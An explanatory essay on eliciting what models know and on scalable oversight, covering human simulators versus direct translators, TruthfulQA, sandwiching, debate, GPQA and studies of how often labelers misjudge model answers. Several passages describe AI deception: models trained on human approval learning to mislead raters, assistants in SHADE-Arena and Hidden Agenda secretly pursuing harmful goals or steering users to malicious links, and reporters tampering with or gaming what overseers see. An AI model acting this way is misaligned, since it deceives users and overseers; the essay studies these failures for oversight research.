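The two reporters also compute their answers differently, even when the answers match. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result applies to training that depends only on a model's behavior, so it doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internal computation. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to use differences in that computation to favor the direct translator, and look for a case in which each would fail.

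One method penalises complexity. A simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons, while a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to the person's. But a larger predictor may need a larger mapping, while the model of the person stays the same size, so beyond some point the simulator is simpler.

Another method relies on the predictor working out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera will show. Developers could penalise a reporter that waits for the predicted footage before answering. However, a reporter could still save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that the person will think so. If a robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, this reporter will answer "safe" before it can tell whether the diamond will be stolen.

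A third method is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose a plan has a harmless-looking feature that, unknown to people, gives it a 49% chance of tampering with the camera. The vault also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the footage shows a diamond about half the time. A person who considers tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely beforehand would consider them equally likely explanations for the diamond in the footage. Across many such plans, a simulator therefore assigns a 25% chance to tampering and a 25% chance to the diamond being safe, but only a 0.5% chance to both, compared with about 6% if the two events were independent. A person could notice this pattern without knowing what happened in any single case, though a more elaborate simulator might learn to hide it.

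These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not that they usually do. Christiano and colleagues are still interested in combining a penalty for slow computation with one for inconsistency.

Researchers often train a simple classifier to find signals inside a language model that track whether a statement is true. On the 960 questions where the model and the labelers agree, a signal for "this is true" matches a signal for "a labeler would call this true", so a classifier trained on those questions could have found either. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the related difficulty of distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other internal representations. To check which signal the classifier found, researchers need some questions where the two differ. If their model knows little that its usual labelers don't, they can create such questions by choosing labelers who know less.

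### TruthfulQA and imitation of the wrong people

A model can repeat human errors without simulating its labelers. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* (2021) that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One question asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 said you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said only that you smash a mirror.

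The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person who answered 250 of them, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, scored 94%. These figures count "no comment" as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The questions were unusually hard for GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues had tested 437 of them on it and kept only those that it didn't consistently answer correctly.

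Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at reproducing their training text, including its misconceptions.

GPT-3 had learned to imitate people who write web pages, and labelers who check their facts avoid many of the mistakes on those pages. If the participant's score is typical of such careful labelers, a model that simulated them would have scored about 94%, and they would be right and GPT-3 wrong on at least 36% of the questions. The low score therefore doesn't fit human simulation, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 concealed the truth either. Lin and colleagues note that it would be hard to establish whether a model that gave a wrong answer "knows" the right one.

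Labelers with two minutes and a search engine would reject most of these falsehoods, so training on their judgments should make either reporter more truthful. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update by the benchmark's creators, reports that larger models no longer do worse, even before post-training, and that post-training seems to improve truthfulness substantially. In the new version, models choose between one correct and one incorrect answer. The update estimates that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was close to human level.

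*KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) gave the 790 two-choice questions to seven newer models, and three scored above 97%. Small models that write their own answers still do much worse. The three open models that Valjakka and colleagues studied gave wrong answers 30.6% of the time on TruthfulQA. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) used an AI judge, which rated 70% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as truthful.

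| Format | Who answered | Truthful or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Best GPT-3 model, 2021 | 58% |
| Written answers | One person, 2021 | 94% |
| Written answers | Three small open models, combined | 69% |
| Written answers | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 70% |
| Two choices | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.3% |
| Two choices | GPT-5 | 97.7% |
| Two choices | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% |

Two-choice scores aren't comparable with scores for written answers, partly because the wording of the choices sometimes gives away the correct one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false. They also cite a language model that reached 83% after training on the answer choices alone.

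In 2021, Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions. The researcher disagreed with the answer key on 7 of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the researcher's own mistakes. If careful labelers disagree with the key as often, their answers would differ from Gemini 2.5 Pro's on at most about 9% of the two-choice questions. The model would score about 5 points higher than they would, a gap smaller than the 7% of the key that the researcher disputed. A leading model's score on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence of whether it reports what it knows or what careful labelers would say.

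## Sandwiching: non-experts below the model, experts above it

Careful labelers do almost as well as leading models on TruthfulQA, so few of its questions distinguish the two groups. An experimenter can get more questions that do by choosing labelers who know less than the model, as long as someone else knows enough to write the answer key. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed such an experiment, called *sandwiching* because the model is between people who know less than it does and people who know more.

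### Cotra's design

Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3. As Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain, the model had memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. It might repeat either when someone asked about a symptom. The experiment would go as follows:

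1. The experimenters choose a task on which the model could do better than ordinary people but worse than specialists, and which no program can score automatically.
2. People without medical training try to get the best possible advice out of the model. They may question it in any way they like or train it further, but they may not consult clinicians or the medical literature.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the advice is reliable.
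4. Clinicians check whether it is, and compare the model with one trained under their own supervision.
5. If the advice falls short, the researchers change the method and start again.

The non-experts are the labelers, and the experts supply the answer key. Without the restriction in the second step, a developer could train the model on expert advice. That might well produce a good medical chatbot but would not help with subjects on which the model knows more than any expert.

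Cotra described models like GPT-3 as "narrowly superhuman". One reader objected that "narrowly" was hard to justify, because if GPT-3 knew more medicine than the average person, it probably also knew more about mechanics, chemistry, politics and almost anything else people write about. A tool that drew good medical advice from it would then draw good advice on most subjects. Another reader thought GPT-3's abilities might be more uneven, because predicting a drug's side effects could be a much simpler computation than holding a conversation. The size of the knowledge gap depends mainly on who the labelers are if the first reader is right, but heavily on the questions if the second is.

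The first reader also pointed out that GPT-3 might not distinguish true medical claims from false ones internally. In that case there would be no such knowledge to elicit, and the labelers would need some outside source of truth. Another critic compared the non-experts to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. People have faced this problem for centuries, but an owner who knows contract law still usually gets a better contract.

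### People, a model, and the two together

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chatbot. They used four-choice questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. The model received the whole text of a story, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

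The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited five people for each test. They first answered 100 questions while chatting with the model, then a different 100 on their own, without web search. They saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn how to question the model effectively. No experts took part, so the expert scores below are published estimates. The MMLU score is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY score comes from people without a time limit.

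| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method, the model reasoned step by step 20 times and based its answer on the attempt that its reward model scored highest.

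These figures leave out one person from each test who did far better than the rest when working alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues dropped them because the design needs labelers who know less than the model. Including them would raise the scores for people working alone to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

People with the model did better than either did alone, which suggests that each had knowledge the other lacked. Suppose a person with the model answers correctly only if at least one of the two would have been right alone. On MMLU, people get 57.2% of the questions right alone and 75.4% with the model, so the model must be right on at least 18.2% of the questions that people alone get wrong. By the same reasoning, people must be right on at least 9.8% that the model gets wrong even with its best method. The direct translator and the human simulator would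 then differ on at least 28% of the questions.

This is a rough estimate, partly because the assisted and unassisted answers were to different questions. A conversation can also produce a right answer that neither side would have reached alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and found that its answers improved when they asked it to work step by step. Some of the 9.8% may therefore come from participants better drawing out what the model already knew.

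A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation for part of the MMLU result. Participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, a pattern the reanalysis did not find on QuALITY. People may have answered from memory when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

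Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that most people could not answer from memory. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, but not which of its answers were right.

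The participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, while the model scored 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to the right answer. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, worked out the answer from several of them, or both. The rest were mostly slips or guesses.

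Recchia and colleagues also showed half the participants an argument for each answer before the conversation. This helped on questions the model got wrong but did not improve accuracy overall.

A much larger study comes close to Cotra's medical example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

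The three models in the study named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than a control group, most of whom searched the web or relied on what they knew.

Much of the information was lost in conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues examined, the person's first message left out important details. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The scoring also favored long lists, since one relevant condition was enough, and people listed only 1.3 on average.

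Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that may explain why these results differ from Bowman's. People and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Medical Economics describes a similar finding from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. If a developer trains a model on the judgments of people who use it as an assistant, some of the labels will therefore contain mistakes that the model would not have made alone, and those labels favor the human simulator.

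### GPQA: questions that a search engine doesn't answer

The people who answered MMLU questions alone for Bowman and colleagues could not search the web. GPQA, a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tests whether web access would close the gap. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote questions that they intended to be "Google-proof". Other people then tried to answer them:

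- Specialists in the same field, who had doctorates or were studying for one, scored 65%. The figure rises to 74% if clear mistakes that the specialists recognised in retrospect don't count against them.
- Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes on an average question and could use the web freely. Random guessing would give 25%.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, which put it between the non-experts and the experts. The net gap between the model and the non-experts was only five points, much smaller than one might expect from such difficult questions, because both lacked the needed knowledge.

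Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. The best model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) scored 95.5%, and at least ten others were within about 2.5 points of it.

Artificial Analysis prints human scores of 65% and 34% beside these results, but those scores come from all 448 questions. The people whose answers were used to select the Diamond questions can't provide a fair score on them either, because the specialists would get 100% and a majority vote of the non-experts would get zero. Some of those non-experts were unlucky, so a new group would probably do better. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* gives a score of 69.7% for experts on Diamond. If that figure is right, the leading model is now about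 27 points ahead of the specialists, who used to outscore the best models.

### Hiding a text from the judge

Experimenters can also create a gap by withholding information. In one version of *debate*, two copies of a model read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who can't see the story then decides which answer is right. Anyone who reads the story can write the answer key, so experimenters will still have experts as models become more capable.

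The debaters know more than the judge because they have seen information that the judge hasn't. A method that works in this setting may fail when the judge has all the information but can't interpret it.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. The experimenters choose at random whether that answer is right, so a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%. Khan and colleagues (2024) hid texts from the judges and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. But in consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges across a wider range of tasks. On tasks without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

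*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment with human judges. It used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, instead of a hidden text. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each subject. In one pair, the first statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the second was that it merely supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns.

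About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject, for example, that supersonic aircraft never existed. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When several judges voted after a debate, with more confident judges' votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question with each other did not raise accuracy further.

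Debate clearly helped, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the right statement 92.9% of the time without seeing a debate. So in at least 35% of their answers, people who had just read two expert-level arguments were wrong where this model would have been right. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

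More capable debaters may not solve the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the system became stronger.

### Filling in the four cells

Most of these studies report only the accuracy of the people and of the model. These two figures put limits on each cell of the four-way table. For example, GPT-6 Astra misses 3.7% of the Diamond questions, so experts can be right where it is wrong on at most 3.7% of them. The next table gives these limits for each study. It assumes that both scores come from the same questions, and the rows for Bowman and colleagues also assume that a pair is right only when at least one of its members would have been right alone.

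| Model and people compared | Both right (a) | Only model right (b) | Only people right (c) | Both wrong (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU: people alone | 23–47% | 18–43% | 10–34% | 0–25% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY: people alone | 16–39% | 28–51% | 10–33% | 0–23% |
| Recchia and colleagues: people alone | 30–55% | 20–45% | 0–25% | 0–25% |
| Recchia and colleagues: people after the conversation | 62% | 13% | 9% | 16% |
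| Bean and colleagues, conditions: people using a model | under 35% | over 60% | up to 5% | up to 5% |
| GPQA, GPT-4: non-experts with the web | 0–34% | 5–39% | 0–34% | 27–61% |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra: experts | 66–70% | 27–30% | 0–4% | 0–4% |
| Carro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash: people after a debate | 51–58% | 35–42% | 0–7% | 0–7% |

The ranges are wide when the model is mediocre and narrow when it is almost always right. GPT-6 Astra must be right in almost every case where it and the experts disagree.

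The published numbers determine all four cells only for Recchia's participants. Their conversations reduced the net gap from 20 points to 4, but 23% of the questions were still discriminating. An experimenter looking only at the net gap might conclude that labelers with an AI assistant had nearly caught up.

A large gap also means that a test needs far fewer questions. Suppose that a reporter trained by GPQA experts gives GPT-6 Astra's answers to the 198 Diamond questions. The reporter would be right and the experts wrong on 53 to 60 questions, and the experts would be right and the reporter wrong on at most 7. McNemar's test statistic is then at least 6.5, compared with 3.2 for the earlier example of 1,000 questions. The 198 questions would be enough to tell this reporter from a simulator of the experts, because they already have an independent answer key.

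None of these experiments trained such a reporter. Bowman et al. deliberately skipped that step and let people interact with a finished model. Bean et al., Carro et al. and Recchia et al. also measured what people concluded, not what a model would learn from those conclusions.

### When the model passes the experts

GPQA can still test models that beat its experts because each question's writer had already established the answer. For new questions, there may be no one who has done this. Suppose that experts who are right 69.7% of the time wrote the answer key for a model that is right 96.3% of the time. A direct translator would match that key on only 66% to 73% of the questions, while a perfect simulator of the experts would match it on all of them and look more truthful.

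Cotra hoped that researchers could develop a method while experts were still available. If it worked on several subjects and for labelers at several skill levels, it would probably keep working when models became slightly better than the best people. This extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody could confirm that it held for a particular answer without some other source of truth.

One such source is the later outcome. A biopsy can settle a disputed diagnosis, and next year's accounts can settle a forecast of a company's profits. But outcomes can take years, and a single one is weak evidence about a probability, since an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Cotra also worried that sufficiently capable systems could interfere with the instruments that record outcomes, as happens to the camera in the diamond vault.

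Formal checks, such as proof checkers and automated code tests, are faster. But someone still has to make sure the formal statement matches the question the labelers answered, and most questions in medicine or law have no formal statement.

#### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Even if nobody can identify the right answer, several people may each be able to reject a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such rejections.

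Suppose each question has four possible answers, each from a different specialty. The experimenter picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the answer from their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the experimenter knows the answer. Otherwise, the experimenter knows only that one of the other three is right.

A model that gives the right answer never chooses the rejected option. A model that gives a wrong answer chooses it one time in three on average, because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. The model's error rate is therefore three times the rate at which it chooses rejected options. If it does so on 5% of the questions, it is wrong on about 15% and right on about 85%. With K options, the formula is

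accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the model chose the rejected option).

Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so the experimenter needs more of them to get an equally precise estimate. The number of labels must grow by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/A, where K is the number of answer choices and A is the model's accuracy. That factor is about 3.4 for a model that is right 85% of the time on four-choice questions, and 71 for a model that is right 20% of the time on 16-choice questions.

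Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers. From 300 rejections per run, they estimated a small OpenAI model's accuracy on medical exam questions at 92.7%, the same as its score on the full test. On GPQA, their estimate from 120 rejections per run was 59.2%, and the full-test score was 59.5%. That close match was partly luck, since the standard deviation of a single estimate was more than 9 points. The method did poorly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where it gave 10.8% and ordinary labels gave 19.4%.

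An experimenter can measure the knowledge gap by applying the same method only to questions on which the model and the labelers disagree. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 four-choice questions. If the model chooses the rejected option on 10% of the disputed questions and the labelers on 25%, the model is right on about 70% and the labelers on about 25%. That puts roughly 140 questions in cell b and 50 in cell c, even though nobody knows the answer to most of them. With 200 rejections, the model's 70% would have a standard error of about 6 points.

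These calculations assume that the specialists' rejections are correct. If a specialist rejects a correct answer that the model chose, the formula counts the mistake as three wrong answers by the model. Labelers who share the specialist's false belief would have chosen a different answer, so the mistake doesn't lower their score. Yin and colleagues generated their rejections from the known answers instead of asking real specialists, so their results don't show how often such mistakes would occur. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options, so it can't yet replace the clinicians in Cotra's example, who would have to judge the model's free-form advice.

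## How often labelers misjudge what models get right

Participants in the sandwiching experiments mostly worked out their own answers, but labelers often judge answers that a model wrote. To measure how often labelers misjudge, an experimenter can have people and a model judge the same items, then settle disagreements with a more reliable source, such as a slower and more careful panel, a computer test, or the person who planted an error in the item. Researchers have done this for facts, code and suspicious behavior by AI assistants, but the evidence from medicine is less direct.

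### Eight tests, 420 raters and one model

In the broadest comparison, Xu and colleagues found GPT-5-mini 19 points ahead of a majority vote of paid raters. They recruited 420 people from a pool that the platform Prolific had screened for experience in evaluating AI. Each rater was paid £15 an hour and worked through about 18 items in 53 minutes, or roughly three minutes per item. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The answer keys came with the datasets.

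The raters' majority vote was right on 475 of the 952 items, and the model was right on 656. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, or about 85. So both were right on 475 − 85 = 390 items, and the model alone was right on 656 − 390 = 266. Both were wrong on the remaining 211.

| | Raters right | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 390 (41.0%) | 266 (27.9%) |
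| **Model wrong** | 85 (8.9%) | 211 (22.2%) |

The model was right and the raters wrong about three times as often as the reverse. At least 37% of the items are discriminating questions.

However, raters judge something an AI did in only three of the eight tests. They read a transcript and decide whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, the assistant poses as a tutor while trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as click a dubious link. In Web of Lies, it may defend a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, it does routine office work and may secretly carry out a second, harmful task.

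| Test | Items | Raters (majority vote) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| **All five answering tests** | 768 | 46.1% | 67.8% |
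| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| **All three judging tests** | 184 | 65.8% | 73.4% |

The net gap is 22 points when people find an answer and 8 points when they judge an assistant's behavior. Most of those 8 points come from SHADE-Arena, and the net gap on the other two judging tests is only about 3 points. SHADE-Arena's answer key is doubtful. The key labels a transcript innocent if the agent did not complete the harmful task, so a rater who noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. About two thirds of the SHADE-Arena transcripts in the study are deceptive, so someone who called every one suspicious would probably have beaten both the raters and the model.

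The raters and the model disagreed on about 60% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts. Given their scores, only the model matched the key on roughly 38% of all transcripts, and only the raters did on roughly 22%.

Xu and colleagues' figures come from one small model and a group of lay raters. Specialists would surely do better on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5-mini's training data may have included some of the public test questions. The 27.9% in cell b is therefore a fair estimate for generalist raters working quickly, mainly on questions they have to answer themselves.

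### Checking facts

Fact-checking is closer to a labeler's ordinary work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to realistic prompts. 475 people and a specially trained model separately judged whether the sentences were accurate. The study used the judgments of more careful human raters as the correct answers.

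The 475 participants had passed a screening for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could research each sentence online, and spent a little over two minutes on it. The model broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence. It did this 50 times, and its most common verdict was used as its answer. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of five or six participants was right 80.6% of the time, and the model was right 87.7% of the time.

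Jain and colleagues do not report b and c, but they give separate scores for the 280 sentences on which the model's 50 attempts agreed least. These scores narrow the possible ranges of b and c.

| Sentences | Number | Raters (majority vote) | Model | Only model right (b) | Only raters right (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model less sure | 280 | 71.3% | 60.5% | 0–29% | 11–40% |
| Model more sure | 1,638 | 82.2% | 92.4% | 10–18% | 0–8% |
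| All | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 9–19% | 2–12% |

The raters therefore misjudged at least one sentence in twelve that the model judged correctly. Some of these mistakes reflect uncertainty rather than false beliefs, because an answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, but the two reporters would still give different answers about those sentences.

### Looking for bugs in code

Raters in an older study of code review had far more time than those in the fact-checking study, who worked fast. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) drew contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

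Other contractors had planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and their descriptions of the bugs served as the answer key. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code, caught substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did. Those who planted the bugs had been asked to choose ones that a model critic missed at least once in three tries, so the test was probably harder for models than random bugs would have been.

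On planted bugs, b is larger than c. But a reviewer who lists many problems is more likely to include the right one, and the models reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did, which don't count against the catch rate. Every item also contained a bug, so the test left out cases where a person correctly finds nothing wrong and a model raises a false alarm. Those cases belong in cell c.

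McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on real ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and 24% of the time agreed that there was a serious enough problem to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

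The 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out, so it does not mean that a quarter of all the "flawless" labels were wrong. The critique may also have influenced some reviewers to give a lower rating. Even so, the critic helped people find hundreds of errors that the first labeler had missed.

### Medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench scores written answers to health questions against 48,000 criteria. Part of it tests whether doctors can improve a model's answer, which requires them to notice what is wrong or missing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, but scored lowest when they wrote answers unaided. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors.

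GPT-4.1 was also the grader. Its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades agreed with each other, but that doesn't rule out a bias toward answers like its own.

In a later version, HealthBench Professional, doctors had unlimited time and internet access. They scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The test should have been difficult for the model, since about a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to find weaknesses in AI.

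These results make it likely that a doctor who grades such answers will sometimes mark down a correct one. They don't show how often, because a doctor may recognize a good answer that they would not have written. Calculating b and c would require doctors' verdicts on individual claims, which neither test records.

### Why raters err

#### Haste

Xu and colleagues also gave their raters 180 short factual questions, but left them out of the main comparison because the model made almost no mistakes on them. The model scored 98.3%, and the raters scored 81.7% even though they could search the web. The trainer who checked a similar set of questions for OpenAI did much better, so people who take enough care can find most such facts.

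Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking test after the raters had gained experience. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, eliminating almost a third of the mistakes. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because raters also worked more slowly in the later round. They averaged 13 sentences an hour, some of them with AI help, compared with 25 in the first round. Individual raters were still 5 points less accurate than the model.

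#### Missing expertise

The code reviewers had 50 minutes per item, so haste is a poor explanation for what they missed. McAleese and colleagues read the reviews and identified three main causes. The most important was that people wrote fewer comments than the models did. The second was a lack of specialized knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some bugs.

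Clearer instructions or better pay might lead people to write longer reviews. A specialist in the library would catch errors that a generalist might miss even with another hour. Lack of expertise limited GPQA's non-experts in the same way.

#### Convincing wrong answers

A model trained on people's approval may learn to make mistakes that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured raters' errors before and after this training. They used two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems.

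For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers, with access to the passage and the model's argument. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The correct answers came from readers without a time limit for the first task, and from much larger sets of program tests for the second.

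| Task and source of the reward | All verdicts wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, instead of having people assign the reward directly. They chose those tests because their raters also relied on a few simple tests.

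The models became barely more accurate, while the raters approved many more of their wrong answers. In the first row, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and spent slightly more time on the programs after training than before, so they had not become lazier.

Wen and colleagues did not ask the models to judge the same answers, so these error rates combine cells b and d. The rates show that a labeler's error rate depends partly on the model whose answers they grade. Labelers would probably avoid most of the reading errors if they had more time, because the people who wrote the answer key had the same passages and no special expertise. To avoid the programming errors, labelers would need a fuller set of tests.

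#### Trust in the model

When raters use an AI assistant, its mistakes can replace their own. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on 122 items it was unsure about. Raters adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the items the model got right. On the items it got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues' raters, by contrast, did much worse on the questions their model got wrong.

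Jain and colleagues varied what the assistant showed raters, using the sentences their model was least sure about. Without help, raters were 71.3% accurate on the sentences the model judged correctly. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised this to as much as 86%, but made raters significantly less accurate on the sentences the model misjudged. Seeing only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% on the sentences the model judged correctly and did not lower it on those it misjudged.

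More time would not necessarily prevent this kind of error, but hiding the assistant's verdict seems to help. Showing evidence stopped helping once raters had more practice. Practiced raters who saw the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse overall than those who worked alone.

An assistant can also mislead people by deciding what they look at. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini split each problem into smaller questions, answered those it was confident in, passed the rest to a person, and then combined the answers. In one transcript, a tutor secretly steered a user towards a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model turned this transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about the tutor's behavior. This method gave the wrong verdict on all 17 deception items in the test. Unaided raters were right on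 9 of them, and the model alone was right on 14.

### What people catch that models miss

The model and the raters in Xu and colleagues' study did well on different kinds of items, so the 85 items in cell c are not simply lucky guesses. In Hidden Agenda, raters noticed when the assistant was manipulating someone socially, for example by steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. The model missed these cases but caught technical threats that the raters overlooked, such as suspicious links presented as educational material. In FACTS Search, the 12 questions that only the raters answered correctly all needed a single lookup, while the model did better on questions that required several facts in a row.

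If someone could tell in advance which answers to take from people, the combined accuracy would be 68.9% + 8.9% = 77.8%. Xu and colleagues tried rules based on confidence, and the best reached 69.3%. That is only 0.4 points above the model alone, and the study was too small to establish that the gain was real. On the deception tests, none of 39 ways of measuring the model's confidence was noticeably better than chance at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

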